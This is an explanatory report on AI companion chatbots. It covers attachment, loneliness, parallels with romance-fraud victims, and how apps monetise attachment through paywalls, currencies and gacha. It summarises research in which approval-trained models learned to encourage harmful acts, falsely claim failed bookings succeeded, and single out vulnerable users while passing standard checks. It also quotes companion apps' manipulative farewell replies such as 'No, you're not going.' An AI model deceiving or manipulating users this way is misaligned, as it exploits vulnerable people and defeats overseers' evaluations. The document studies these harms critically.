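Loneliness seems common among some companion users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey of 1,006 student Replika users, 90% of whom were lonely, far more than in comparable student groups. But many users have human partners, including 59% of those in the Character.AI survey. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. People in relationships can be lonely too, but a company that looked only for single people would miss many of the users who are attached to its chatbot.

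Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 439 of their participants again about a year later. Those who had kept up heavy or personal use had lower well-being, which was associated with spending less time with other people in person. The effects were very small, and 63% of the original group had dropped out. The second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may also have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot.

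The clearest similarity between chatbot users and fraud victims is when they become involved. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people often turned to chatbots when they were lonely, sad or cut off from others. At such times, people may be more receptive to a fraudster or a chatbot, whatever their personality.

The main difference is that romance fraudsters choose their targets, while companion users come to the chatbot themselves. Romance baiting manuals include instructions to find out whether a target owns a home and a car, so the people fraudsters pursue tend to have something to lose. Many companion users are young adults who are unlikely to have much in savings. A monthly bill that a 60-year-old homeowner would barely notice could put a student into debt. None of these studies measured financial loss, so they describe who uses companion chatbots or becomes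 attached to them, but can't show who loses money.

### Screening a million users

Suppose a companion chatbot company has 1,000,000 users, and 0.5% of them will suffer a serious loss. (Nobody has measured the true figure.) The company screens everyone with a test that catches 80% of those users and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Will suffer serious loss | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
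| Flagged | 4,000 | 99,500 | 103,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 895,500 | 896,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 103,500 people flagged, only 4,000, or about 4%, are at risk. People who are not at risk outnumber those who are by 199 to one, so even a test that looks accurate will produce mostly false alarms if it wrongly flags a modest share of the larger group. For half of the flagged users to be at risk, the test could wrongly flag no more than about 0.4% of people who are not at risk.

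Users flagged by such a test are still nearly eight times as likely as the average user to suffer a serious loss. That could justify offering them an optional spending limit, but it would not justify freezing their accounts.

The traits in the victim studies would be far worse at identifying people at risk. If idealisation distinguished users who will lose money from other users as well as it distinguished fraud victims from other daters, a test based on it that caught 80% of those future victims would also flag nearly two-thirds of everyone else. About 0.6% of the flagged users would be at risk, barely more than in a random sample of users.

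Behaviour may be a better guide to who is at risk. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who used Character.AI intensively were more likely to be still using it a year later, while naming companionship as their main purpose made no difference. Stated purposes can also mislead. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but nearly half of the others had at least one companion-like conversation. Neither study measured spending, but a chatbot company can see directly what its users spend.

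Suppose the company checks the 103,500 flagged users for a sharp rise in spending, using a second test with the same error rates as the first. It would flag 13,150 people, of whom 3,200, or 24%, are at risk. That is a manageable number to contact, but the two tests together would miss 1,800 of the original 5,000 people at risk. The calculation also assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic, because someone the first test wrongly flagged for heavy use may also spend heavily and be happy with it.

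Watching behaviour also shows when to act. But spending may rise only once the harm has begun, and small regular payments may never stand out.

### Do profiles blame the victim?

Buchanan and Whitty concluded that their findings favoured general prevention over targeted measures. But after the panel survey, Whitty suggested that dating sites could aim warnings at certain types of people, and that programmes to prevent repeat victimisation could borrow from Gamblers Anonymous.

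The main objection to profiles is that they attribute the crime to the victim's character. In AARP's survey of older adults, 62% saw victims as targets of crime, but 60% assumed the victims had been naive or too trusting. AARP says shame and such misconceptions are the main reason people don't report their losses. Profiles can also falsely reassure people who don't fit them. For example, a well-educated man of 40 with plenty of friends may decide that warnings about lonely widows don't apply to him.

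Sorell and Whitty's *Online romance scams and victimhood* asks whether victims share responsibility. It considers the cases where this is most tempting to believe: people who keep paying after many meetings have fallen through, people who fall for one fraud after another, and people who pay despite warnings from the authorities. The research on grooming makes blame less convincing in all of these cases, because fraudsters work hard to produce this behaviour. Even if a victim bears some responsibility, that is no reason to offer them less protection.

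Some targeting is unavoidable, since no bank or company can telephone a million customers, but it need not depend on personality. Past victims are an obvious group to help, because many of those Whitty interviewed went back to the same fraudster or fell for another. Banks can also record a customer's difficulties with a vulnerability marker on the account. A chatbot company that tried to infer autism or past trauma from private conversations would be using very sensitive information to make a weak prediction. It could respond to a sudden rise in someone's spending without knowing any of that.

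## How do companion chatbots create attachment when nobody plans a fraud?

Developers train chatbots on signals of what users like, and many users like warmth, flattery and a partner who seems sorry to see them go. A model trained this way can learn to declare affection or plead with people to stay, even if nobody at the company wrote or thought of those lines. Experiments show that training a chatbot on users' approval can make it manipulative, and that people become more attached to a warmer chatbot. It is less clear how much this training explains the behaviour of commercial companion apps, because written personas and users' role-play can produce the same behaviour.

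### How approval becomes a reward

A language model first learns to predict text, including love letters and romantic fiction, so it can write a declaration of love before any further training. Later training changes how often it does. The developer gathers replies, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

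The scores often come from paid annotators, but companies can also use customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or engagement measures such as the number of messages they send. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that user feedback costs nothing to collect, and that companies have a commercial incentive to train on satisfaction or engagement.

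These signals can't distinguish a reply that helped the user from one that merely pleased them or kept them talking. Suppose a user tells a chatbot it's time for bed. "Sleep well" ends the conversation, while "Already? I was about to tell you something" probably gets another message. If the reward is based on the number of messages, the second reply scores higher, and training makes replies like it more common for all users. Flattery does well on thumbs-up ratings for a similar reason, and in both cases the developer may see only that the scores are improving.

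Training can also lead a model to treat vulnerable users differently, because each reply depends on what the user has written. In an invented example, 2% of users approve of bad advice 90% of the time and good advice 40% of the time. The other 98% approve of bad advice 10% of the time and good advice 80% of the time. Giving everyone good advice earns approval 79.2% of the time, and giving everyone bad advice earns it 11.6% of the time. Giving bad advice to the susceptible 2% and good advice to the rest earns approval 80.2% of the time, the highest rate of the three.

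More generally, if a share *p* of users is susceptible, the average reward is *p* × (reward from susceptible users) + (1 − *p*) × (reward from everyone else). A model that can distinguish the two groups can raise the first term without lowering the second, so targeting susceptible users gives the highest average reward however small *p* is. A smaller *p* reduces the gain and makes targeting harder to learn in training.

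### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, stopping when the ratings no longer improved.

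In one scenario, simulated therapy clients who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, gave a thumbs-up to replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them. In another, a booking tool failed without the customer seeing it, and the model learned to report that the booking had gone through, though nobody had told it to lie.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy clients susceptible. The model learned to encourage those clients while giving the others appropriate advice. The clients' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible or over-dependent, but Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on those hints.

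Safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples did little to protect the therapy clients, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but the booking assistant then learned to talk customers out of travelling rather than lie to them. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original. A company could therefore train a model that harms a small minority of users, run the usual tests, and find nothing wrong.

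The study shows what can happen with simulated users whom the researchers designed to be exploitable. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the study did not measure attachment. The same problems appeared in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Later research has looked at commercial models and real people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 100 test prompts to 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest that companies may be causing this by training on ratings of single conversations. This explanation fits what Williams and colleagues found, but companies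 may also have made their chatbots friendlier on purpose.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

Kirk and colleagues also ran the largest controlled test of whether relationship-seeking behaviour makes people attached. They identified a pattern in Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour, then added or subtracted it to make five versions of the model, from very cold (−1) through the ordinary model (0) to very warm (+1).

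In a four-week trial, 2,028 British adults used one of these versions, assigned at random, for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed emotional topics and the other half politics. Half also had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions roughly a month later. The table compares people given the warm versions with those given the cold ones in the four-week trial.

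| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | no detectable difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal matters | +2.5 |
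| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

These differences are modest, but they come from short conversations that people were paid to have. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by about two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warm ones. Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the study ending.

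Kirk and colleagues found that liking fell over the month while separation distress rose for 23% of participants. They describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research. Warm versions of the chatbot produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of cold ones. The figure was one in 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one. They looked only at whether each measure went up or down, so the pattern could include people whose feelings barely changed, and it is far from a diagnosis of addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but no proof of true psychological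 attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

Attachment was greatest at a warmth setting of +0.5, but the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.3, so ordinary assistants are already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. Memory of earlier conversations made surprisingly little difference.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports similar sadness outside the laboratory, where some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality.

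### Do companion chatbots relieve loneliness?

Companion chatbots seem to make people feel less lonely for a while. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) cite their group's earlier research, in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, writes that a short session helped about as much as talking to another person. Moen's article is on an app maker's website, but it also reports the evidence against companions.

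The benefit is harder to find after a few weeks. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia assigned nearly 300 new students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI companion, or write one sentence a day in a journal. According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), only those who texted a person were less lonely after two weeks, and the companion did no better than the journal. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but after a month they had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general well-being.

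These results don't necessarily conflict. A conversation can comfort someone for an evening without changing how many friends they have. If so, the loneliness returns and the person has a reason to open the app again.

Longer studies suggest that heavy use may make loneliness worse. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to Hedrih's summary, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots, and doing so may have left them lonelier later. The study did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so something else in people's lives could explain both the chatbot use and the loneliness. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that users who confided most in their companions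 had the lowest well-being, but this could be because unhappy people have more to confide.

Randomised experiments give some support to the idea that chatbots displace human contact or make it less satisfying. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely (β = −0.10) and spent more time with other people. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some now asked a person for help instead, so the experiment did not test companionship. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that effect across five studies with 3,075 participants. People who get used to a chatbot that always agrees with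 them may find it harder work to spend time with friends.

*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab suggesting that ChatGPT may ease loneliness but increase dependence. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports a similar trade-off.

### What happens when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer conversations. Because a goodbye signals that the app is about to lose the user's attention, the researchers examined how companion apps respond.

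The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular apps, 1,200 in all. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. In a later experiment, the team tested five of these tactics on people.

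| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages people sent after goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% | 3.60 |
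| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not said it | 3% | not tested |
| Neutral reply, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, never replied manipulatively. It focuses on well-being, belongs to a public benefit corporation, and sold no premium extras at the time.

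The abstract gives the overall share of manipulative replies as 43%, but the figure to use is 37.4%, from the results section. It matches the counts for the five apps other than Flourish, which add up to 374 out of 1,000. Including Flourish would lower the share to 31%. The 43% figure matches neither count and may be left over from an earlier draft. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, puts the share at "over one-third".

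De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or a manipulative one, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. All five tactics kept people talking longer. The strongest was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which raised the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60 and added about 80 seconds. The researchers call this a 14-fold boost, which seems to count only the increase, since the total was nearly 16 times as high. Both figures are large mainly because people who got a neutral reply hardly ever wrote again.

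Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and one participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

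In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on an established bond. But these experiments used short chats, so they can't show how a plea to stay affects someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. Guilt made no detectable difference here, but it might in a long relationship.

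In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined receiving it. Replies that sounded needy or tried to restrain the user from leaving made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. The "one more thing" reply, which appeals to curiosity, did not, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked both engagement and cancellations would therefore tend to keep the curiosity reply and drop the needy and restraining ones. Training a chatbot on those two measures could lead to the same result without anyone deciding on it.

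Most users know that their companion is software, but Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that this knowledge doesn't change how their brains respond.

### Training, persona and role-play

A companion chatbot's pleading or possessiveness can come from its training, from a persona, or from the user. A persona is a written description that the model receives before the conversation starts, such as "a jealous boyfriend who hates being alone". The company, the user, or another member of the public may write it. The user can also gradually steer the conversation into a romance.

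It is usually impossible to tell from the outside why a chatbot acts like a romantic partner. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Theodore, a customised version of Claude that calls itself "possessive, protective, devoted". Its user, a woman whom Tait calls Vera, started out using AI for tasks like counting the calories in her dogs' food, and says the relationship "just kind of happened". Theodore's possessiveness could come from Vera's customisation, from months of conversation or from Anthropic's training. In other cases, the user plainly chose some of the romance. *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (Marigold and Logel, 2026) recounts how the relationship researcher Denise Marigold bought a Replika subscription, picked an attractive middle-aged avatar and named it Nate.

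In the farewell study, GPT-4o made only casual conversation before saying goodbye, so long romantic role-play can't be the only cause of the tactics. Personas are harder to rule out. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have come with instructions to be clingy. But Character.AI had a lower rate than Replika, which offers a single companion, so a choice of characters doesn't explain the tactics by itself. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples.

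Kirk and colleagues come closer to isolating the model's own behaviour, since they changed its internal activity and randomly assigned people to versions. They showed that this behaviour affects attachment, but they produced it directly rather than through approval training. A better test of training would compare a model before and after approval training, using the same persona and scripted user, then repeat the comparison without the persona. Companies are best placed to run this test because they have the earlier versions of their models.

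When a chatbot learns in training to plead with users to stay, without anyone choosing the words, the pleading is only partly unintended because the company chose the reward that produced it. Williams and colleagues had shown by 2024 that rewarding users' approval could produce manipulation, so a company that rewards it now can foresee the risk. If the company then finds that the pleading keeps people online and leaves it in place, the pleading is no longer an accident. Flourish's record suggests that companies can avoid these replies, though Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

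Whoever writes a clingy persona does so intentionally. The writer may be a member of the public who wanted an entertaining character, or one the platform pays based on how many messages users send. The company may never have read the character's description, but it decides how to pay creators and which characters to promote.

Role-play is the cause of attachment that the company can most plausibly call unintended, since a user who asks for a jealous lover gets one. But a user who agrees to jealousy in a story hasn't necessarily agreed to let the chatbot obstruct a real attempt to log off. The company's training and instructions still affect whether the chatbot stops role-playing when the user wants to leave.

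## How does attachment to a chatbot turn into spending?

Companion apps turn attachment into spending mostly by charging for parts of the relationship. A user may pay to become the companion's romantic partner, to see what it remembers about them, or to buy it clothes. Somebody has to design the payment screens and set the prices, whereas a chatbot can learn to plead with users without anyone planning it. Researchers have documented these designs in detail but know much less about how far they increase spending, because they have studied the apps rather than users' bills.

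### An audit of five companion apps

The most detailed evidence comes from *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), in which Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues audited Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the most widely used ones that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise a character.

The audit had three rounds. In the first, a researcher opened the app, made an account and created a character. In the second, the researcher tried everything available without paying, including the chat, settings, shops and games. In the third, the researcher bought a little in-app currency and then a subscription, tried the features this unlocked, and followed the steps to cancel. The researcher stayed away from the app for four hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. For the second and third rounds, two people independently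 reviewed the recordings of each app and noted any dark patterns, then compared notes.

The researchers sorted the dark patterns into three groups. Information-flow patterns hide, delay or distort something the user needs to know. HiWaifu, for example, lists some features as free but puts their limits in the small print. Choice-architecture patterns make some options harder to notice or choose, as when an app has a large "subscribe" button and only a small X for declining. The "other" group includes pop-up ads that appear just as the user wants to see the next screen.

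| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

Many of these patterns concerned money. The researchers noted 15 on subscription pages and another 20 in the apps' own advertisements for subscriptions. The information that apps obscured was often about prices.

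The totals are a poor way to rank the apps, since researchers will find more to count in an app with more screens. Some entries are also debatable. The two annotators disagreed about 11 of the 89 "other" patterns, often over whether something was manipulative or ordinary marketing. They disagreed less about the remaining groups, with four disputes over information flow and eight over choice architecture.

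A more serious limitation is that the audit shows only what a new user saw in November 2025. The researchers did not keep up a relationship for months, so they could not see what an app offers someone who has reached a high level or grown attached to a character. They also tested each app with a single account, registered to a man seeking female characters, and did not measure how users responded to the designs.

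### Paying for parts of the relationship

Paradot told the researcher that it was creating memories of their conversations. When the researcher clicked to see them, the app showed a pitch to upgrade instead. All five apps revealed that a feature cost money only after the user had taken steps to use it. By then, the user has put in some effort and knows what they would miss by not paying. Paradot also charges users to see memories based on what they themselves told the companion.

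Companion apps can also charge for better memory. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, describes a paid mode in Replika that is supposed to give better answers and remember more of the chat. This could be worth paying for, since users often complain that their companions forget things. But people who have confided a lot lose more when the companion forgets, so the upgrade is likely to appeal most to those who are already attached.

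Replika also charges for romance. Its help page for the Pro subscription lists the option to set the relationship status to "Romantic Partner", along with unblurred messages and photos. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, describe a user who received blurred "romantic selfies" from Replika and tried to view one but could not. The companion replied, "No worries! Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together." The reply promotes the subscription and presents a charge to the user as something the couple will do together. Joshi and colleagues drew their list of 37 dark patterns from earlier research and used cases like this as illustrations, so they cannot say how common such replies are.

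Replika, Linky and Paradot also give the relationship a level. Users raise it through certain actions in the app, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy" with the character. Levelling up takes time rather than money, but it can bring users closer to a purchase. Linky puts its daily reward of free currency on the subscription screen, so users see the subscription options whenever they collect it. According to Replika's *Gems & Coins*, users earn coins for levelling up and for opening the app each day, and subscribers also receive gems.

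Joshi and colleagues also describe a tactic from video games in which players must pay to keep something they already have. They had not seen it in chatbots by May 2026, but they warn that a company could threaten to erase a companion's memories unless the user upgrades. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, some users were distressed, and one described the retirement as "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". Their distress suggests that a threat to erase a companion's memories could be powerful.

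An ordinary subscription may already have a similar effect without anyone making a threat. Someone who pays for romantic status with a chatbot presumably loses it when they stop paying, so after a year they may be paying to avoid a breakup.

### Coins, gems and random draws

All five apps use in-app currency. The user buys coins with real money, then spends them on a gift, an outfit or extra content. The second purchase has no price in pounds or dollars, so it is easy to lose track of the cost. Free coins make spending even harder to track, because they mix with the ones the user paid for. Apps could avoid much of this confusion by showing what the coins are worth in real money. PikPok's *Why is there a dollar amount next to my Gems?* explains that the games company does this with gems to help players see what they are spending.

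The App Store listing for Skywork AI's *Linky AI* shows how hard it can be to work out what a coin is worth. A pack of 180 coins appears at both $1.99 and $2.99 (in Australian dollars), and another pack at $2.99 contains 360. The largest pack has 14,200 coins for $149.99. Depending on the pack, a coin costs from 0.8 to 1.7 cents. The cheaper small packs may be introductory offers, but the listing doesn't label them that way.

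The listing mentions gifts but gives no prices for them, so suppose one costs 500 coins. No pack contains exactly 500. Someone who can get both of the cheaper small packs would pay $4.98 for 540 coins. Someone who buys the 1,080-coin pack would pay $14.99 and have 580 coins left. Rauh and colleagues call such leftovers "loose change" and argue that they encourage people to stay in the app and use them up.

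Replika has two currencies. Users can earn coins by playing, while gems mostly cost real money. Replika's *What are Coins & Gems* explains that coins buy most items but some rare ones require gems. According to Replika's *How do Traits & Interests work*, a trait such as "Sassy" changes how the companion talks, and users cannot earn traits through conversation. Someone who wants a more playful companion therefore has to buy a trait with coins or gems.

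Linky also sells random draws, known as gacha, in which the user spends currency to draw a card without knowing how rare it will be. The app's game centre includes slot machines, and the App Store warns that Linky contains "Loot Boxes", or paid random rewards.

With a random draw, nobody can know in advance what a particular card will cost. If each draw had a 1% chance of producing the card, a user would need 100 draws on average, but about 37% of users would still not have it after 100. Some would spend several times the average. Whitty used research on gambling to explain why romance fraud victims keep paying after a near win. A draw that just misses the wanted card could have the same effect, and the comparison with gambling is much closer here because the app contains an actual game of chance.

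### What a month can cost

Replika's prices show how the charges add up. App Pricing Lab, a website that tracks app prices, recorded these US prices on 30 March 2026. The example assumes that one pack of gems covers one personality trait, because the price list doesn't include the number of gems a trait costs.

| Purchase | Charge | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| One month's subscription | $14.99 | $14.99 |
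| A "Backpack of Gems" | $9.99 | $24.98 |
| One personality trait, bought with those gems | nothing more | $24.98 |
| A second backpack, if the gems run out | $9.99 | $34.97 |

Buying a trait with gems seems free because the user has already paid for them. One pack of gems raises the month's bill by two-thirds.

The same list has another monthly subscription at $7.99 and another Backpack of Gems at $5.99, so some users may pay much less. Replika's Philippine App Store listing shows five annual prices, from ₱1,490 to ₱2,590, and most of their names don't explain the difference. Rauh and colleagues also found that Replika and Nomi did not make clear what a subscription included.

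A user who spent $24.98 every month would pay about $300 a year and take almost seven years to reach $2,020, the typical loss in American reports of romance fraud. A companion app is therefore affordable for most people, but packs of currency allow much higher spending than the subscription price suggests. Someone who bought Linky's largest pack once a week would spend about 7,800 Australian dollars a year. Price lists can't show how many people spend anywhere near that much.

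In 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots*, Michal Luria describes the designs as mostly small and incremental, but warns that they can add up to harms that include financial loss. A bank could easily overlook the payments, as it could in romance frauds built on small, frequent requests.

### When the companion appears beside the bill

Replika shows the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens, so the user decides whether to pay while looking at the partner who would supposedly benefit. The companion also acts happy when the user buys things for it.

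Rauh and colleagues could not agree whether a thank-you message after a purchase is a dark pattern. Many users would expect a partner to be pleased with a present, and a companion that ignored one would seem broken. The message also comes after the user has paid, so it can't have influenced that purchase, but it can influence the next one because the user learns that spending produces affection. Romance fraudsters also reward payment with affection, although they withdraw it when the victim refuses to pay. A company could test the effect by sending some users a plain receipt and others a grateful message, then comparing their spending over the following month.

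The companion may also discourage the user from cancelling a subscription. The researchers told each character they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply, much like the farewell replies that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Replika's asked what was making them want to "cancel our chats". These were single replies, so they are weak evidence of how the apps usually respond. Rauh and colleagues also found that every app except Nomi gave unclear information about how to unsubscribe. A user who is already reluctant to hurt the companion may give up if cancelling is also confusing.

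### What developers say they do

An audit can show that a paywall appears at an awkward moment, but not why. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) draws on interviews with four people who had built small companion or roleplay platforms, some of whom were frank about their reasons.

Noé Campo built Seewa AI alone in three weeks. It gives users ten free messages a day and sells subscriptions at $12.49 and $24.99 a month. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," Campo said. Users can choose a custom character's physical traits for free, but hit a paywall when they click "create". Like Paradot with its memories, Seewa charges users for something they have already helped to make.

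Campo also built an automated system that emails users who haven't replied for several days. The emails refer to the user's last conversation, and a sample reads, "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Campo designed the system to bring people back, so the emails are not a side effect of training. The system also depends on private disclosures. Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted and would stay between them and their companion, but Campo could read all of them.

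Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month. At its prices, that means four to eight subscribers, or 1% to 2% of users. Campo called getting people to pay "the ugly part". The site shows that a developer can try hard to make money from attachment and still earn very little, at least in the first few months.

Dennis Colley took a different approach with HereHaven, which offers unlimited free messages. Paying users get longer replies, more personas and several chats with the same character. HereHaven still charges for a richer relationship, but it doesn't interrupt conversations to demand payment. Companion companies can evidently sell subscriptions without limiting contact, though it isn't clear whether attached users spend more with or without those limits.

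Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter and has since sold it, said the aim was to "just maximise engagement". The average user spent about half an hour a day on the platform, and the top 1% spent three or four hours. If payments follow a similar pattern, a small group of heavy users could account for much of a company's income. This is a guess, because Luong gave no spending figures.

What four small developers told reporters may be incomplete, and it doesn't show how Replika or Character.AI operate. But Rauh and colleagues saw similar late paywalls in the five larger apps, so Campo's methods are not unusual.

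The Bureau also cites an estimate by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that the UK's AI companion sector earned about £1.3bn in 2024. That is several times Appfigures' worldwide total for companion apps for all years up to July 2025. Website payments may explain part of the gap, but the two organisations must also define the sector very differently.

### Does a warm chatbot make people comply?

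Paywalls matter more because people's feelings about a chatbot can affect what they do for it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could win people's trust and then persuade them to do something.

The 22 participants, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. The human partners were people from the university who did this as part of their regular work, after six hours of training. Both partners tried to build trust through friendly, supportive, non-romantic conversation.

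On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. About ten participants (46%) did so for the AI agent, and about four (18%) did so for the human partners. Participants also reported trusting the agent more (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another described its company as "almost addictive".

The result for trust is stronger than the result for compliance. The six-person gap in compliance could be partly due to chance. On an exact test for paired results, it would be statistically significant only if everyone who installed the human partner's app had also installed the agent's. The agent and the human partners also used different pretexts to recommend different apps. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, and some participants may have had more use for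 one than the other.

The experiment doesn't isolate warmth either. The agent may have done better because it was more attentive, or because its human rivals were novices, while real fraudsters have months of practice. Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth and measured attachment, but did not ask people for a favour at the end. An experiment that varied warmth and then asked for a favour would show whether warmth itself makes people more compliant. So far, Gressel and colleagues have shown that a friendly AI agent can get some people to do a small favour after a week.

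Installing a free app takes a minute and is easy to undo, so it is very different from losing money. The participants also knew they were in a university study, which gave them good reason to think the request was safe. Gressel and colleagues say that the 46% figure reflects trust and does not predict financial loss.

Interviews with former scam compound workers suggest that winning a victim's trust is only part of the job. In one group of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% worked on finding victims and building trust. Across 145 interviews, insiders said that senior specialists took over when it was time to get the money. Criminal groups would have little need for these specialists if trust alone made victims pay.

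Unlike the participants, companion users also know that their partner is software. Knowing this could make them less willing to do the chatbot a favour, although people who buy clothes for an avatar don't need to think it is human.

The experiment is probably more relevant to small purchases than to large losses. Buying a $9.99 pack of gems with a stored card takes about as much effort as installing an app, and many users can afford it. A chatbot that could never persuade anyone to send £20,000 to a stranger might still persuade many people to spend another ten dollars.

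### Advertising, recommendations and assistants that buy

A company can also make money from attached users who never buy anything from it. HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video advertisement every time a user opens a chat, so someone who opens a chat ten times a day watches ten advertisements. These users lose time, but they lose money only if an advertisement leads to a purchase they regret.

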